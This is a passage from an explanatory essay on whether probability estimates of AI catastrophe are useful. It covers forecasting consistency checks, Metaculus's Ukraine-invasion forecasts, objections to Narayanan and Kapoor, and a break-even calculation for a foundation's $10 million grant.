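People who defend these probabilities don't usually claim that they are accurate. A product manager at Metaculus who replied to the essay argued that numbers let people see where they disagree. Phrases such as "very unlikely" mean different things to different readers, and even calling a risk negligible is a forecast.

Numbers also let people check whether their beliefs fit together. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and gives a 1% chance that AI-assisted hackers shut down the US power grid for a day. How worried would she be if they did? Her answer has a ceiling, because

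P(catastrophe given attack) ≤ P(catastrophe) ÷ P(attack) = 0.000001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.0001.

If she says that such an attack would raise her estimate to one in 1,000, ten times the ceiling, at least one of her numbers has to change. Someone who says only that the risk is "negligible" can't find this inconsistency.

The Metaculus manager's best example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021 the site's forecasters gave it a 34% chance, while commentators were still explaining why it probably wouldn't happen. The forecast was 45% in late January and passed 70% around February 11, about two weeks before the invasion. These forecasts were useful even though each war is unique in some way. But forecasters had many past wars and satellite images of the troops to go on, and it's hard to name the equivalent for AI catastrophe.

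Another reply is that a decision implies a risk estimate even if nobody states one. A government that does nothing about AI is acting as though the risk is too small to justify action. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help across a range of risk estimates, and even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked them why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. The reader also asked how they could be sure that restricting AI would make matters worse when they think so little can be known. Both objections seem reasonable based on this essay, though Narayanan and Kapoor had promised to argue for the claim about restrictions in a later one.

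A second reader raised an objection that should worry funders more, which is that policymakers need to know how much an action would change the risk, and they can't learn that from a single probability of catastrophe. For asteroids, we can work out the risk if nobody tried to deflect one, then ask how much a deflection programme would reduce it. But AI companies work on making their systems controllable as an ordinary part of building a product, so there is no clear baseline without safety work. The $10 million grant estimate had the same gap. Its least certain input was the share of the risk that doubling the field would remove, which surveys about extinction don't measure.

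#### Has anyone changed their mind?

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor again reject cost-benefit calculations that rest on such probabilities. They recommend policies that make society more resilient whatever AI turns out to do.

Later evidence has undercut one of their supporting claims. In 2024 they wrote that if anyone did use these estimates, the superforecasters' deserved more trust than the AI experts', because research had found that trained forecasters outperform specialists. A year later, the tournament's results showed that the two groups were equally accurate overall and that the superforecasters were less accurate on AI. This removes an argument for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%, though the reasons already given for doubting the 3% still hold.

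Alexander notes that a forecast from a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, while AI systems now match top forecasters on ordinary questions. A foundation can get a probability of catastrophe from several of these systems in an afternoon, but it still has no way to score those estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these numbers in public policy, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could accept. They say that forecasts may well help companies and other private decision makers. A foundation is a private decision maker, so it can risk its own money on a hunch without first convincing every reasonable person.

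Staff may not need a precise risk estimate to decide on the grant. With the other inputs unchanged, the $10 million grant breaks even with the $5,000 benchmark when the risk of catastrophe is 0.025%, or one in 4,000. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, the grant is about 15 times as good as the benchmark, and at one in a million it is about 1/250 as good. Staff who can't choose between 0.38% and 10% may still agree on whether the risk is above one in 4,000.
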